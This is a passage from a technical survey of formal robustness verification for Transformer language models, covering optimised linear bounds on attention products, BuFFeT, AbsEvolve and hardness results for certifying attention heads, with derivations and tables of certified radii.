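The quadratic bound has a smaller mean gap than any plane, but this advantage disappears when the verifier replaces the bound with a tangent plane. Even before this step, the quadratic bound is no tighter than the two fixed planes used together, because $w^2/2$ never exceeds $|w|$ when $w$ is between −2 and 2. No convex lower bound is tighter than the two planes together. The diagonal of the square divides it into two triangles. On each triangle, a convex function can't rise above the plane through its values at the corners, and a lower bound can't exceed the product there. The bound therefore can't rise above the plane through the product's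 values at the corners, which is one of the two fixed planes.

Interpolation avoids carrying both planes through back-substitution. When both factors are affine in the perturbation, the best single $\alpha$ gives the same lower bound as the two planes together. The verifier chooses $\alpha$ to maximise the bound's minimum over the perturbation set. The bound is linear in $\alpha$ and affine in the input, so, by the minimax theorem, choosing the better $\alpha$ separately at each input gives the same result, and that choice gives $|w|-1$. An optimised plane with a mean gap of 1 can thus match a pair with a mean gap of 1/3, which is further evidence that the mean gap is a poor guide.

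These comparisons hold on the box of input ranges, but in a deep network, back-substitution can evaluate a plane outside that box, because it replaces $x$ and $y$ with lines that may go beyond their known ranges. For example, a sound lower line for a ReLU can be negative even though the ReLU's output never is. Interpolation should therefore do better in most cases, but the algebra does not guarantee this for a whole network, and the optimiser also has to find the better plane.

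### What the optimiser adjusts, and towards what

The parameters have limits that the optimiser must respect. With $\alpha=1.5$, for example, the lower plane would reach 2 at the corner $s=t=1$, where the product is 1, so the bound would be unsound. Huang and colleagues avoid having to enforce the limits by expressing each parameter through a sigmoid of an unrestricted number $\lambda$:

$$x_0=l_x+\frac{u_x-l_x}{1+e^{-\lambda}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\lambda}}-1 .$$

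Whatever value $\lambda$ takes, $x_0$ stays inside its range and $\alpha$ stays between −1 and 1, so every step of the search yields a sound bound.

After back-substitution, the lower bound on any neuron over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original input $X_0$ has the closed form

$$W(\lambda)\,X_0+b(\lambda)-\epsilon\,\|W(\lambda)\|_q ,$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for all the parameters together. The slopes of the planes are smooth functions of the parameters. Back-substitution combines these slopes by adding, multiplying and separating positive from negative coefficients, and each of these operations has a derivative except at isolated kinks. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can therefore differentiate the final number with respect to every parameter in one backward pass, as it does when training a network. In the running example, the upper limit on $qk$ is $1.25+|\beta|/2$.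 Its derivative at a negative $\beta$ is −1/2, which tells the optimiser to raise $\beta$ towards zero.

Gradients matter because there are too many parameters to tune by trying values one at a time. Giving each of the half a million products in an attention layer its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$ takes about a million parameters.

Huang and colleagues give two objectives. To analyse the ranges inside a network, the optimiser works layer by layer and minimises the sum of the neurons' interval widths in each layer. Narrower ranges help later layers because the gap between a product and its planes scales with $r_xr_y$. If both factors' ranges shrink by 10 per cent, the gap shrinks by 19 per cent.

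For robustness, the optimiser adds a layer that computes the correct class's score minus the incorrect class's score, and maximises the lower bound of this difference. If the bound becomes positive, the proof is complete. The optimiser can select a plane that widens some intermediate range, as long as the final bound improves.

Neither objective is convex in the parameters, so gradient descent can get stuck and the starting point matters. The tangent family starts at $\lambda=0$, which is the midpoint plane. The interpolated family starts at $\lambda=-4$, where $\alpha$ is about −0.96, close to CROWN-BaF's plane. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so a small change in $\lambda$ moves $\alpha$ about one fourteenth as far as at $\lambda=0$. With plain gradient descent at Huang and colleagues' step size of 0.2, the interpolated family's upper plane in the running example would need roughly 300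 steps to reach the optimum at zero, while the tangent family starts at the optimum.

### Certified radii with one to three layers

The experiments use networks of the 2020 design with one to three layers, trained on Yelp and SST. Huang and colleagues took 20 correctly classified sentences from each dataset and perturbed one word at a time, which gave 60 instances (pairs of a sentence and a word position) for Yelp and 50 for SST. A binary search with about 15 verification attempts found the certified radius for each instance and method.

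The table gives average radii in the Euclidean norm. The numbers in brackets are wins, meaning instances on which a method certified a strictly larger radius than both others.

| Network | CROWN-BaF | Tangent planes | Interpolated planes | Gain from interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 (1) | 0.3179 (20) | 0.3232 (31) | 5.4% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 (4) | 0.2108 (0) | 0.2213 (56) | 4.9% |
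| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 (0) | 0.1356 (2) | 0.1415 (58) | 8.8% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 (7) | 0.4306 (7) | 0.4680 (17) | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 (0) | 0.3351 (5) | 0.3362 (45) | 2.2% |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 (0) | 0.2728 (0) | 0.2786 (44) | 3.0% |

The interpolated planes give the largest average radius in all 18 settings, counting those here and those in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. The gains over CROWN-BaF are small but consistent, ranging from 0.3 to 10.3 per cent. On the three-layer Yelp network, interpolation gives a larger radius on 58 of 60 instances in every norm.

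In the running example, optimising the planes raised the largest provable $r$ from 0.41 to 0.71. The gain was far smaller in every network, because there the first-order effects on the two factors cancel only in part and the softmax bounds remain loose. Huang and colleagues describe the improved softmax bounds of 2023 as complementary to the new planes and suggest combining the two in future work.

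Adding a layer still shrinks the certified radius by more than optimisation enlarges it. On Yelp, the optimised radius with three layers is about a third smaller than the radius that CROWN-BaF's fixed planes certify with two. The networks were trained separately, so part of the difference may be because the three-layer network is actually less robust.

The results also don't include an upper limit on the true safe radius, such as the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer. They show which verifier is tighter, but not how close either certified radius is to the true one. On the three-layer Yelp network of 2020, the distance to the nearest such word was 15 times the certified radius. Increasing the certified radius by 9 per cent would reduce that ratio only to about 14.

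### Where the tangent planes lose

Huang and colleagues state in their abstract that both families outperform the existing approach. The radii support this for interpolation but only partly for tangents. On the one-layer SST network, the tangent planes certify average radii 7.5 to 8.3 per cent smaller than CROWN-BaF's in all three norms. On the two-layer Yelp network, their average radii are slightly smaller than CROWN-BaF's in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms and equal in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In the other 12 settings, their average radii are larger.

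The algebra shows that an optimiser restricted to tangents can't reproduce CROWN-BaF's plane, which can cause such losses where that plane is already close to the best choice. The one-layer SST network may be such a case, because interpolation, which starts close to CROWN-BaF's planes, improves on them there by less than 1 per cent.

Tangents still give the better result in 76 of 990 comparisons, counting each instance once per norm, and 48 of these are on the one-layer Yelp network. Such cases should be rare if the optimiser always found the best interpolated planes. The different starting points are a likely explanation. When the best plane is near the middle of the family, the tangent search starts close to it, while the interpolated search has to cross the flat part of the sigmoid. Also running the interpolated search from $\alpha=0$ and keeping the better result would test this.

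CROWN-BaF wins 54 comparisons, 43 of them on the one-layer SST network. In the $\ell_1$ norm on that network, it wins 22 instances and interpolation wins 21. Huang and colleagues note that interpolation should never do worse in theory, because its family of planes includes CROWN-BaF's, and they attribute the losses to the non-convex search. The sigmoid may contribute to the smallest losses, since it approaches −1 but never reaches it. Liu and colleagues, who derived the same interpolated planes using a ReLU, also report one case where their optimiser ended below the baseline.

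### Interval widths and running time

Huang and colleagues also measured interval widths inside a three-layer network. Each attention layer has two sets of products, so there are six places to measure. At each one, they averaged the widths over all neurons and compared the result with CROWN-BaF's. The adjustable planes gave narrower intervals, and their relative advantage grew with depth, as one would expect when narrower inputs lead to tighter planes in the next layer.

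This test used a Euclidean radius of 0.3, which is larger than the average radius that any of the methods can certify on either three-layer network. On Yelp it is more than twice the best average. The intervals are therefore widest where few proofs succeed, and a percentage reduction in width at this radius does not produce an equal percentage gain in certified radius.

Huang and colleagues expect greater advantages on larger networks. The interval widths and the SST radii support this, with the Euclidean gain on SST rising from 0.5 per cent with one layer to 3.0 per cent with three. The Yelp radii are less clear, because the gain falls slightly at two layers before rising at three. In the $\ell_1$ norm, the largest Yelp gain is on the one-layer network.

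The optimisation makes verification about five times slower. On a three-layer network, checking one instance at one radius takes up to 100 seconds, versus up to 21 for CROWN-BaF. At 15 attempts per instance, finding one certified radius can take 25 minutes instead of about five. The extra time is easiest to justify when CROWN-BaF narrowly fails at a radius a user needs. A sensible procedure would try the fixed planes first and optimise only if they fail.

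### Two claims about 85 per cent

The paper gives the figure of 85 per cent twice, with different meanings. In the introduction, Huang and colleagues write that their approach can verify 85 per cent of the instances that existing methods cannot. In the results, they write that it performs better than the baseline in more than 85 per cent of cases.

The data support the statement in the results. The two new variants together win 849 of 990 comparisons, or 85.8 per cent. One entry must be wrong, because it lists 54 wins for interpolation on the 50 instances for the two-layer SST network in the $\ell_1$ norm. The share would be 85.4 per cent if the correct number is 50, or 84.7 per cent if it is 44, as on the three-layer network. The true share of cases in which at least one variant beats CROWN-BaF may be higher, because a tie between the two variants counts as a win for neither. Interpolation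 alone wins about 78 per cent of the comparisons.

Testing the statement in the introduction would require a different experiment, with a fixed radius and a count of how many instances the new method proves among those that existing methods fail to prove at that radius. GenBaB was tested this way on vision Transformers, and it certified 242 of 300 images that plain CROWN could not.

A larger certified radius doesn't show what share of failures the new method fixes, because that share depends on the radius chosen. If CROWN-BaF certifies an instance up to 0.1300 and interpolation certifies it up to 0.1415, the averages for the three-layer Yelp network, then only interpolation proves the instance robust at a radius of 0.135, and both methods fail at 0.15. With gains of a few per cent, the share drops quickly as the radius increases. The claim in the abstract is more cautious: the approach verifies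 "many instances" that existing methods cannot.

"Existing methods" is also too broad, because Huang and colleagues compared their method only with CROWN-BaF. They did not test it against DeepT, GaLileo or α,β-CROWN. When used with GenBaB, α,β-CROWN also optimises the bounds on other operations. The experiments show that adjusting the planes for products works better than leaving them fixed, but not whether the resulting verifier is better than one that adjusts everything.

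## Adjustable bounds reached by other routes (2025 and 2026)

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published BuFFeT, another verifier with adjustable planes for the products in attention. They derive the planes differently from Huang and colleagues, but a few lines of algebra show that the two sets of planes are the same.

### A minimum written as a ReLU

CROWN-BaF bounds each product from above with one fixed plane, although a second plane is equally sound. For a query entry $q$ in $[l_q,u_q]$ and a key entry $k$ in $[l_k,u_k]$, the two planes are

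$$U_1=u_k\,q+l_q\,k-l_qu_k,\qquad U_2=l_k\,q+u_q\,k-u_ql_k .$$

Taking the smaller of the two at each point gives a tighter bound than either plane alone. However, the result has a fold where the planes cross, so it isn't affine. Liu and colleagues write this minimum as

$$\min(U_1,U_2)=U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2).$$

Where $U_1$ is smaller, the ReLU outputs zero, so the result is $U_1$. Where $U_1$ is larger, the ReLU outputs $U_1 - U_2$, and subtracting this from $U_1$ gives $U_2$.

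Because the formula subtracts the ReLU, an affine upper bound on the product requires only a line below the ReLU. Verifiers for feed-forward networks already use the lines $az$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, and substituting one of them gives

$$qk\;\le\;U_1-a\,(U_1-U_2)=(1-a)\,U_1+a\,U_2 .$$

For the lower bound, the larger of the two lower planes is $L_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(L_2-L_1)$. This again requires only a line below the ReLU.

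In the running example, where $q=1+d$ and $k=1-d$, the planes are $1.25+d$ and $1.25-d$. The ReLU's input is therefore $2d$, and the adjustable plane is $1.25+(1-2a)d$.

### The same planes with different parameters

The expression $(1-a)U_1+aU_2$ is a weighted average of the fixed planes, as in the interpolated family of January 2026. To convert between the parameters, write $m_k$ for the midpoint of the range of $k$ and $r_k$ for half its width. The coefficient of $q$ is then

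$$(1-a)\,u_k+a\,l_k=m_k-(2a-1)\,r_k .$$

In the January formula, this coefficient is $m_k-\beta r_k$, so $\beta=2a-1$. The same substitution makes the coefficient of $k$ and the constant term match, and setting $\alpha=2a-1$ makes the lower planes match. GenBaB's 2024 weight runs in the opposite direction.

| Upper plane | BuFFeT, $a$ | January 2026, $\beta$ | GenBaB, $\beta'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
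| CROWN-BaF | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternative fixed plane | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues do not cite the January paper, and they mention GenBaB only as an example of branch-and-bound. All three groups still arrived at this family, because for any sound plane on a product, some interpolated plane is at least as tight everywhere on the box of input ranges.

The rescaled coordinates $s$ and $t$, which run from −1 to 1, allow a short proof that every sound lower plane lies on or below some interpolated plane. At the corners $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, a sound plane can be no higher than −1, the height of every interpolated plane there. Let $v$ be the sound plane's height at $(1,1)$. A plane's heights at opposite corners have the same sum for both pairs, so the sound plane's height at $(-1,-1)$ is at most $-2-v$. If $v$ is at least −3, the interpolated plane with $\alpha=(v+1)/2$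 has heights $v$ and $-2-v$ at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. If $v$ is below −3, the interpolated plane with $\alpha=-1$ has heights −3 and 1 there, and no sound plane can exceed 1 at $(-1,-1)$. In both cases, the interpolated plane is at least as high as the sound plane at all four corners and therefore on the whole box.

A new derivation can therefore change how a verifier searches for a plane, but it cannot produce a better plane for a single product over the box.

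Liu and colleagues hope that writing the bound with a ReLU will let researchers apply other techniques for ReLU networks to attention. Branch-and-bound is one candidate, but splitting this ReLU at zero gains little by itself. In the running example, the better plane gives an upper limit of 1.25 both for $d\le0$ and for $d\ge0$, the same as $a=0.5$ gives without a split. GenBaB lowered the limit to 1.083 by splitting the range of $q$, because narrower ranges bring the planes closer to the product. Splitting the ReLU would have a similar effect only if the verifier also used the condition on $d$ to narrow the ranges of $q$ and $k$.

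### A rule that always ties

BuFFeT has two variants. The faster one, r-BuFFeT, sets each $a$ to 0 or 1 by the rule that DeepPoly uses for ReLUs. If the ReLU's input ranges over $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, the area between its upper and lower lines is

$$\frac{u(u-l)}{2}\;\text{ for } a=0,\qquad \frac{-l(u-l)}{2}\;\text{ for } a=1 .$$

The rule picks the smaller area, so it sets $a=0$ if $|l|>u$ and $a=1$ if $u>|l|$. This amounts to choosing one of the two fixed planes for each bound on each product.

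However, the paper's formula for $u$ and $l$ makes the areas equal every time. It finds the largest value of $U_1-U_2$ by setting $q$ to the top of its range and $k$ to the bottom, and the smallest value by doing the opposite. Multiplying out gives

$$u=(u_q-l_q)(u_k-l_k),\qquad l=-(u_q-l_q)(u_k-l_k).$$

In the running example, $u=1$ and $l=-1$. The rule as printed never determines which plane to use, which is unsurprising because the planes have equal mean gaps and mirror each other on the box.

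Yet r-BuFFeT's certified radii differ from CROWN-BaF's in the experiments. The paper's appendix may explain why. It gives a slightly different version of the rule for ordinary ReLUs, in which the slope is 0 if the negative part of the range is larger and 1 otherwise. If the code applies this version to products, every tie gives $a=1$, and r-BuFFeT would always use the alternative pair of planes that the 2020 paper derived but set aside. Rounding errors could also break some ties arbitrarily.

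Alternatively, the verifier may find $u$ and $l$ by substituting back to the word embeddings, as the appendix describes for other bounds. This would account for the link between $q$ and $k$ and could give an asymmetric range. In the first attention layer, however, $q$ and $k$ are affine functions of the embeddings, so at the centre of the perturbation ball both are at the midpoints of their ranges and $U_1=U_2$. The range of $U_1-U_2$ is therefore symmetric around zero, and the tie remains for query-key products in that layer. Asymmetry can arise only after earlier nonlinear operations have separated the lower and upper affine bounds on $q$ and $k$.

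The paper gives no other formula for $u$ and $l$, so it is unclear whether r-BuFFeT's gains come from choosing planes case by case or from always using the alternative pair. The paper's code is public, and printing $u$ and $l$ for a few products would show which explanation is right.

### Optimising the parameters

The slower variant, o-BuFFeT, treats every $a$ as adjustable. If $M$ is the lower bound on the margin, the optimiser minimises

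$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-M}\bigr),$$

which falls as $M$ rises. It uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter to its recent gradients. The search can stop as soon as $M$ is positive.

Liu and colleagues ran o-BuFFeT on three Yelp problems for 1,000 steps each, starting from random parameters. In one, CROWN-BaF's fixed planes already prove the property, while o-BuFFeT needs about 100 steps to make the margin positive and about 600 to exceed CROWN-BaF's margin. In another, CROWN-BaF fails and o-BuFFeT succeeds after about 800 steps.

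A random start thus wastes time on problems that the fixed planes can solve immediately. Liu and colleagues propose starting from CROWN-BaF's planes in future work to improve efficiency. If the verifier also kept the best margin found during the search, its result at a given radius could never be worse than CROWN-BaF's.

### Results on 1,400 tasks

The experiments use ten networks, five trained on SST and five on Yelp. Each set has four Transformers, with one, two, three and six layers, and the four-layer TinyBERT. Apart from TinyBERT, the networks have eight attention heads and represent each word with 512 numbers, both double the figures in the 2020 design. For each network, Liu and colleagues computed certified radii for 140 tasks in which one word varies within an $\ell_1$ ball.

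Because such a ball may contain few meaningful words, they suggest combining BuFFeT with existing methods that enclose such words in a box.

With one layer, both variants perform about as well as CROWN-BaF on SST and slightly better on Yelp. Their advantage grows with depth. At six layers, r-BuFFeT's radius is up to 1.8 times as large as CROWN-BaF's, and o-BuFFeT's is up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest gain is about 2.7 times on both datasets.

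r-BuFFeT does worse than CROWN-BaF on some tasks, including some on the six-layer Yelp network and on both versions of TinyBERT. o-BuFFeT does worse on only one of the 1,400 tasks, which involves the three-layer Yelp network.

The table shows average times in seconds for most of the networks.

| Network | CROWN-BaF | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
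| SST, 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.7 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.92 | 1.26 | 78 |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.1 | 9.4 | 673 |
| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.3 | 3.3 | 175 |

Across all ten networks, r-BuFFeT takes 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as CROWN-BaF, and o-BuFFeT takes 34 to 97 times as long. Liu and colleagues reason that one optimisation step takes about as long as one CROWN-BaF pass, so these ratios roughly equal the average number of steps.

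If so, the main experiments probably used a limit far below 1,000 steps per attempt. A failed attempt uses all its steps, and a binary search normally includes several failures, so a limit of 1,000 would have produced a much higher average. Under the lower limit, a problem that needs 800 steps would count as a failure, so a longer search might certify larger radii.

### Why the gains look larger than in January

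In the January experiments, the same family of planes increased average radii by at most 10.3 per cent. Several differences between the studies could explain why Liu and colleagues report a factor of 3.6.

The 3.6-fold increase in certified radius is the largest on any task, not an average. Suppose CROWN-BaF certifies a radius of 0.01 on one task and 0.99 on another. Raising only the first to 0.036 multiplies it by 3.6 but increases the average radius by just 2.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare the distributions of radii in box plots but do not report average gains.

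They rescale CROWN-BaF's radii to run from 0 to 1 in their plots and do not say whether they calculated the largest gains before or after rescaling, which adds some uncertainty. If the rescaling subtracts the smallest radius first, it changes the ratios. With a smallest radius of 0.01, for example, an improvement from 0.02 to 0.03 would look like a doubling.

Depth probably explains much of the rest, since the January experiments stopped at three layers. CROWN-BaF's bounds become very loose in deeper networks, as the comparison with DeepT showed. Better planes could therefore produce large average gains at six layers, but the reported maxima do not establish that they did.

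The choice of norm matters much less. Averaged over the six January networks, interpolation increased the radius by 5.4 per cent in the $\ell_1$ norm, which Liu and colleagues use, and by 4.1 per cent in each of the other two norms.

The amount of searching may matter too. Huang and colleagues report that optimisation made verification about five times slower, compared with 34 to 97 times for o-BuFFeT. If a step takes about as long as a CROWN-BaF pass in both systems, Huang and colleagues' optimiser took only a few steps per attempt. It also used plain gradient descent and started where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so it may have missed much of the possible gain. Running both optimisers on the same six-layer networks and comparing average radii would test this.

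### Combining better planes with better softmax bounds

Liu and colleagues also combined their adjustable planes with the 2023 softmax bounds, in a small test on the three-layer SST network. They fixed the radius, ran 100 optimisation steps from $a=0$, and measured how much each method raised the lower bound on the margin.

| Method | Average gain in margin |
|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp softmax bounds | 1.18% |
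| o-BuFFeT | 0.46% |
| Both | 1.61% |

The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, which supports the claim that the methods reduce different errors. But the percentages are a poor guide to certified radii. A method's margin bound is close to zero at its certified radius, so even a tiny improvement there would be a large percentage, though it would be a small one at a much smaller radius.

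The softmax bounds raise the margin about two and a half times as much as the adjustable planes do. Even the best choice of $a$ leaves part of the error in each product, so this comparison doesn't show that the softmax causes more looseness than the products.

### Constructing adjustable rules automatically

So far, researchers have designed each family of bounds by hand for one operation. *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) automates this step for the analysis of ordinary programs. An early version appeared in July 2025, and the final version appeared at PLDI in June 2026.

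The AbsEvolve system works with abstract domains whose shapes are defined by linear inequalities. Given a shape and an operation, its UPOSE algorithm constructs a formula with adjustable parameters, and every allowed setting of those parameters gives a sound output shape. A second algorithm, AGG, uses gradients to search for the setting that best meets an objective chosen by the user. The user also chooses the number of search steps, so the same formula can give a quick, rough answer or a slower, more precise one.

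An example from Gomber and colleagues shows what a fixed rule can miss. Suppose an analyser has derived that $x\le10$, $1\le y\le11$, $x-y\le-1$ and $x+y\le21$, and the next instruction replaces $x$ with $x-y$. The third inequality means the new $x$ is at most −1. But to save time, ELINA, an established analysis library, uses only the separate ranges of $x$ and $y$, which give an upper bound of 9. It therefore cannot prove that $x$ never becomes positive in a loop that lowers $x$ by 1 on each pass.

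A weighted average of the two bounds illustrates how an adjustable rule could recover the lost precision:

$$x_{\text{new}}\;\le\;9(1-\lambda)-\lambda=9-10\lambda,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

Every $\lambda$ in this range is sound. The derivative is −10, so an optimiser minimising the limit raises $\lambda$ until it reaches the exact bound at $\lambda=1$. The interpolated planes for products work the same way.

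AbsEvolve can also derive one rule for a sequence of instructions. Suppose $x-y=20$, and a program replaces $x$ with $x+y$ and then $y$ with $2y$. The difference is still 20 afterwards, but between the two instructions the relation is $x-2y=20$. The Octagon domain can't express this intermediate relation because it records only bounds on variables and on their pairwise sums and differences. An analyser that handles the instructions one at a time therefore loses the fact that the final difference is 20, while a joint rule can keep it. Per-operation relaxations of attention lose information for a similar reason.

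Gomber and colleagues evaluated AbsEvolve on the domains of Octagons, Zones (which record differences between variables) and Polyhedra (which allow any linear inequalities). They report that AbsEvolve reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

The listed results do not include attention or the softmax. UPOSE supports quadratic operations, and query-key products in the first attention layer are quadratic functions of the embeddings. In the running example, a rule for the whole expression $1-d^2$ could in principle give the exact upper limit of 1, which no plane in the interpolated family achieves. The softmax would be harder to include because it also requires exponentials and division, which are not among the paper's example operations. AbsEvolve uses ELINA's fixed rules for operations that UPOSE doesn't support.

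The number of inequalities would be another obstacle, since an Octagon on $n$ variables has up to $2n^2$. A 32-word sentence with 256 numbers per word has 8,192 variables at each layer, and so up to about 134 million inequalities. Applying the approach to Transformers would therefore probably require a domain that takes less computation, such as affine bounds in terms of the perturbed embeddings.

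## What no choice of parameters can remove (November 2026)

No choice of slopes can remove all the error, even if an optimiser finds the best plane for every product in attention. Ataei, of the University of Toronto, derives a lower bound on the remaining error in a preprint on certifying single attention heads. Existing verifiers for attention do not guarantee how close their bounds are to the true values, so a small certified radius may come from a fragile network or a loose verifier.

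The preprint studies one attention head with fixed weights. Each word that the head reads can vary within its own box or ball. The head's output is a vector, so the user picks a direction and asks how far the output can move along it. Write $s_j$ for the score of word $j$ and $h_j$ for its value along that direction. The output is then

$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} ,$$

and the worst case is the largest $\varphi$ over all permitted inputs. The difficulty of finding it depends on whether the query can vary.

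### With a fixed query, the worst case is computable

The output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)$ is positive. If the query is fixed, $s_j$ and $h_j$ depend only on word $j$, so the verifier can maximise each term separately and add the maxima. Their sum is positive exactly when some input makes the output exceed $\lambda$. A binary search over $\lambda$ then finds the worst case to any desired accuracy.

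Suppose one word is fixed, with score 0 and value 0, and another has score $d$ and value $1-d$, where $d$ lies between −1 and 1. To test $\lambda=0.5$, the verifier maximises $e^d(0.5-d)$, which has a maximum of 0.607. The fixed word contributes −0.5, so the total is positive and some input gives an output above 0.5. For $\lambda=0.6$, the total is $0.549-0.6$, which is negative, so no input gives an output of 0.6. The search converges to the maximum output, 0.567.

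A verifier that uses only the range of each score and each value can't get close to this number. The second word's score lies in [−1, 1] and its value in [0, 2], so the verifier must allow for the highest score together with the highest value, which gives 1.46. If the score and the value depended on two separate perturbations, the ranges would be the same and the output could reach 1.46, so any bound based on the ranges alone has to cover that case too. This also applies to the exact softmax bound of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, which is the tightest that score intervals allow when the values are fixed.

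Ataei's method runs in polynomial time for boxes and Euclidean balls, and returns an input that attains the worst case. On heads of GPT-2 small, it takes a median of 0.13 seconds.

Lists of synonyms are easy too, even if the query word has synonyms of its own. The verifier fixes the query to each of its candidates in turn and solves the resulting fixed-query problem. For the earlier example of twenty words with five options each, it solves only five such problems and computes about 500 scores. This method applies to a single head, so it doesn't replace DeepT's certification of whole networks against synonym substitution.

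### With a varying query, the problem is NP-hard

If the query and another word both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard, even when the head reads only these two words. No algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Ataei proves this by encoding maximum cut, a problem known to be hard, in an attention score. The problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A vector $u'$ with one entry of +1 or −1 for each vertex describes such a division. For an edge between vertices $a$ and $b$, the difference $u'_a-u'_b$ is 0 if they are in the same group and ±2 if they are not.

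Let $Q$ be a matrix with two rows for each edge, one computing $u'_a-u'_b$ and the other computing $u'_b-u'_a$. A second vector $u$ has one sign for each row and can make every nonzero result positive. Each edge between the groups then contributes 4, so the maximum value of $u^\top Qu'$ is four times the maximum cut.

The reduction puts $u$ into the query word and $u'$ into the other word, and chooses the head's weights so that the score between them is $u^\top Qu'/T$, where $T$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $Q$. The query's score with itself is 0. The other word has value 1 and the query word has value 0, so the output is

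$$\varphi=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u^\top Qu'/T}} .$$

The entries of $u$ and $u'$ can take any value between −1 and 1, but the maximum of $u^\top Qu'$ still occurs at corners of the boxes, where every entry is +1 or −1. The output rises with the score, so computing the exact worst case would also give the maximum cut.

For a triangle, $T$ is 12 and the best cut contains two of the three edges, so the largest score is $8/12$ and the largest output is 0.66. A cut with all three edges would give 0.73, so checking whether the output can reach 0.7 determines whether such a cut exists. This is trivial for three vertices, but for a large graph the verifier would be solving a problem with no known fast method.

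Even approximating the output's range closely is computationally hard. Ataei rescales the construction so that the score ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. A change of 1.12 in one score changes the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of about three. A polynomial-time verifier that always came within 1/200 of the output's range on such heads would also estimate the maximum cut with an error of at most 3.8 per cent. Håstad proved in 2001 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below about 6 per cent for maximum cut unless P = NP.

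In both proofs the values are fixed and the softmax is a simple increasing function of one score, so the hardness comes from multiplying a varying query by a varying key. The hardness also depends on the inputs ranging over boxes, whose corners encode the divisions of the graph. For two words in balls centred on zero, with fixed values, the largest score is easy to compute. The complexity for balls with more words or with varying values remains open. These results concern the hardest instances, so a fast method may still work well on the heads of a trained network.

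### Why an affine bound must overshoot at the centre

The limit on per-operation relaxations has a short proof. Let $g$ be a function with $g(0)=0$, and let $\ell$ be an affine function that lies above $g$ on a box centred at 0. For a corner $v$ of the box, the opposite corner is $-v$, and the value of an affine function at the centre is the average of its values at two opposite corners. Therefore

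$$\ell(0)=\frac{\ell(v)+\ell(-v)}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{g(v)+g(-v)}{2}.$$

If $g$ is positive at both corners, $\ell$ has to be positive at the centre, although $g$ is zero there.

In the running example, $q=1+d$ and $k=1-d$, with $d$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The box of ranges has opposite corners (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5), where the products are 0.25 and 2.25. An affine upper bound that holds on the whole box must cover both corners, even though no input reaches either. At their midpoint, where $d=0$, the bound is therefore at least the average of the two products, 1.25, while the true product is 1.

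For a general product, the excess at the centre is at least $r_qr_k$, where $r_q$ and $r_k$ are half the widths of the two ranges. The interpolated planes that Huang and colleagues optimise have exactly this minimum excess. In the example, the planes are $1.25-\beta d$, which equals 1.25 at $d=0$ for every $\beta$.

When a verifier adds up many operations, the excesses in their bounds also add up, because the original input lies at the centre of every box at once. The true function may not grow in the same way. For example, let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ vary within a Euclidean ball of radius 1 centred at zero, so that the maximum of $x_1^2+\dots+x_n^2$ is 1. Each $x_i$ ranges over [−1, 1], and any line above $x_i^2$ on that range is at least 1 at zero. A verifier that bounds each square separately by a line therefore gets an upper bound of at least $n$, although no input makes more than one of the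 squares equal to 1.

The constant 1 is an affine upper bound on the whole sum over the ball, so the loss comes from bounding the squares one at a time rather than from using affine bounds.

More generally, when the terms are squares of linear functions of the perturbation, the excess depends on how many directions they involve. If all the squares vary along the same direction, their maxima occur together and the sum of the separate maxima is correct. If they vary along $n$ perpendicular directions with equal strength, that sum is $n$ times too large. Ataei calls this factor the effective rank.

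### A factor of 767 in layer normalisation

The variance inside layer normalisation has this structure because it is the average of the squared deviations from the mean. If a vector of $n$ entries moves within a Euclidean ball of radius $\rho$, the second-order part of the change in its variance is at most $\rho^2/n$. Each entry's deviation from the mean can change by up to $\rho\sqrt{1-1/n}$, so bounding the squares separately gives a bound of at least $(n-1)\rho^2/n$, which is $n-1$ times as large. This factor is 767 for GPT-2 small, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 768 numbers.

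The factor is large, but for small perturbations it multiplies a tiny quantity. If the perturbation is 0.1 per cent of the length of the centred vector, the excess is about 0.08 per cent of the variance. The excess grows with the square of the radius, reaching 7.7 per cent of the variance for a perturbation of 1 per cent and more than the whole variance for 4 per cent.

The factor of 767 also applies only to upper bounds on the variance. Shi and colleagues traced the looseness they found in 2020 to the lower bounds on the squares, so the factor doesn't directly explain their result.

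A constraint on the whole vector can avoid part of the problem. The normalised entries always have mean zero, and their squares add up to about $n$. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this to bound every normalised entry between $-\sqrt{n-1}$ and $\sqrt{n-1}$, before the learned scale and shift, however large the perturbation is. In the earlier two-entry example, these bounds are −1 and 1. The normalised first entry was always 1, so the upper bound is exact, whereas interval arithmetic gave 3.

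### Why tuned bounds can still help

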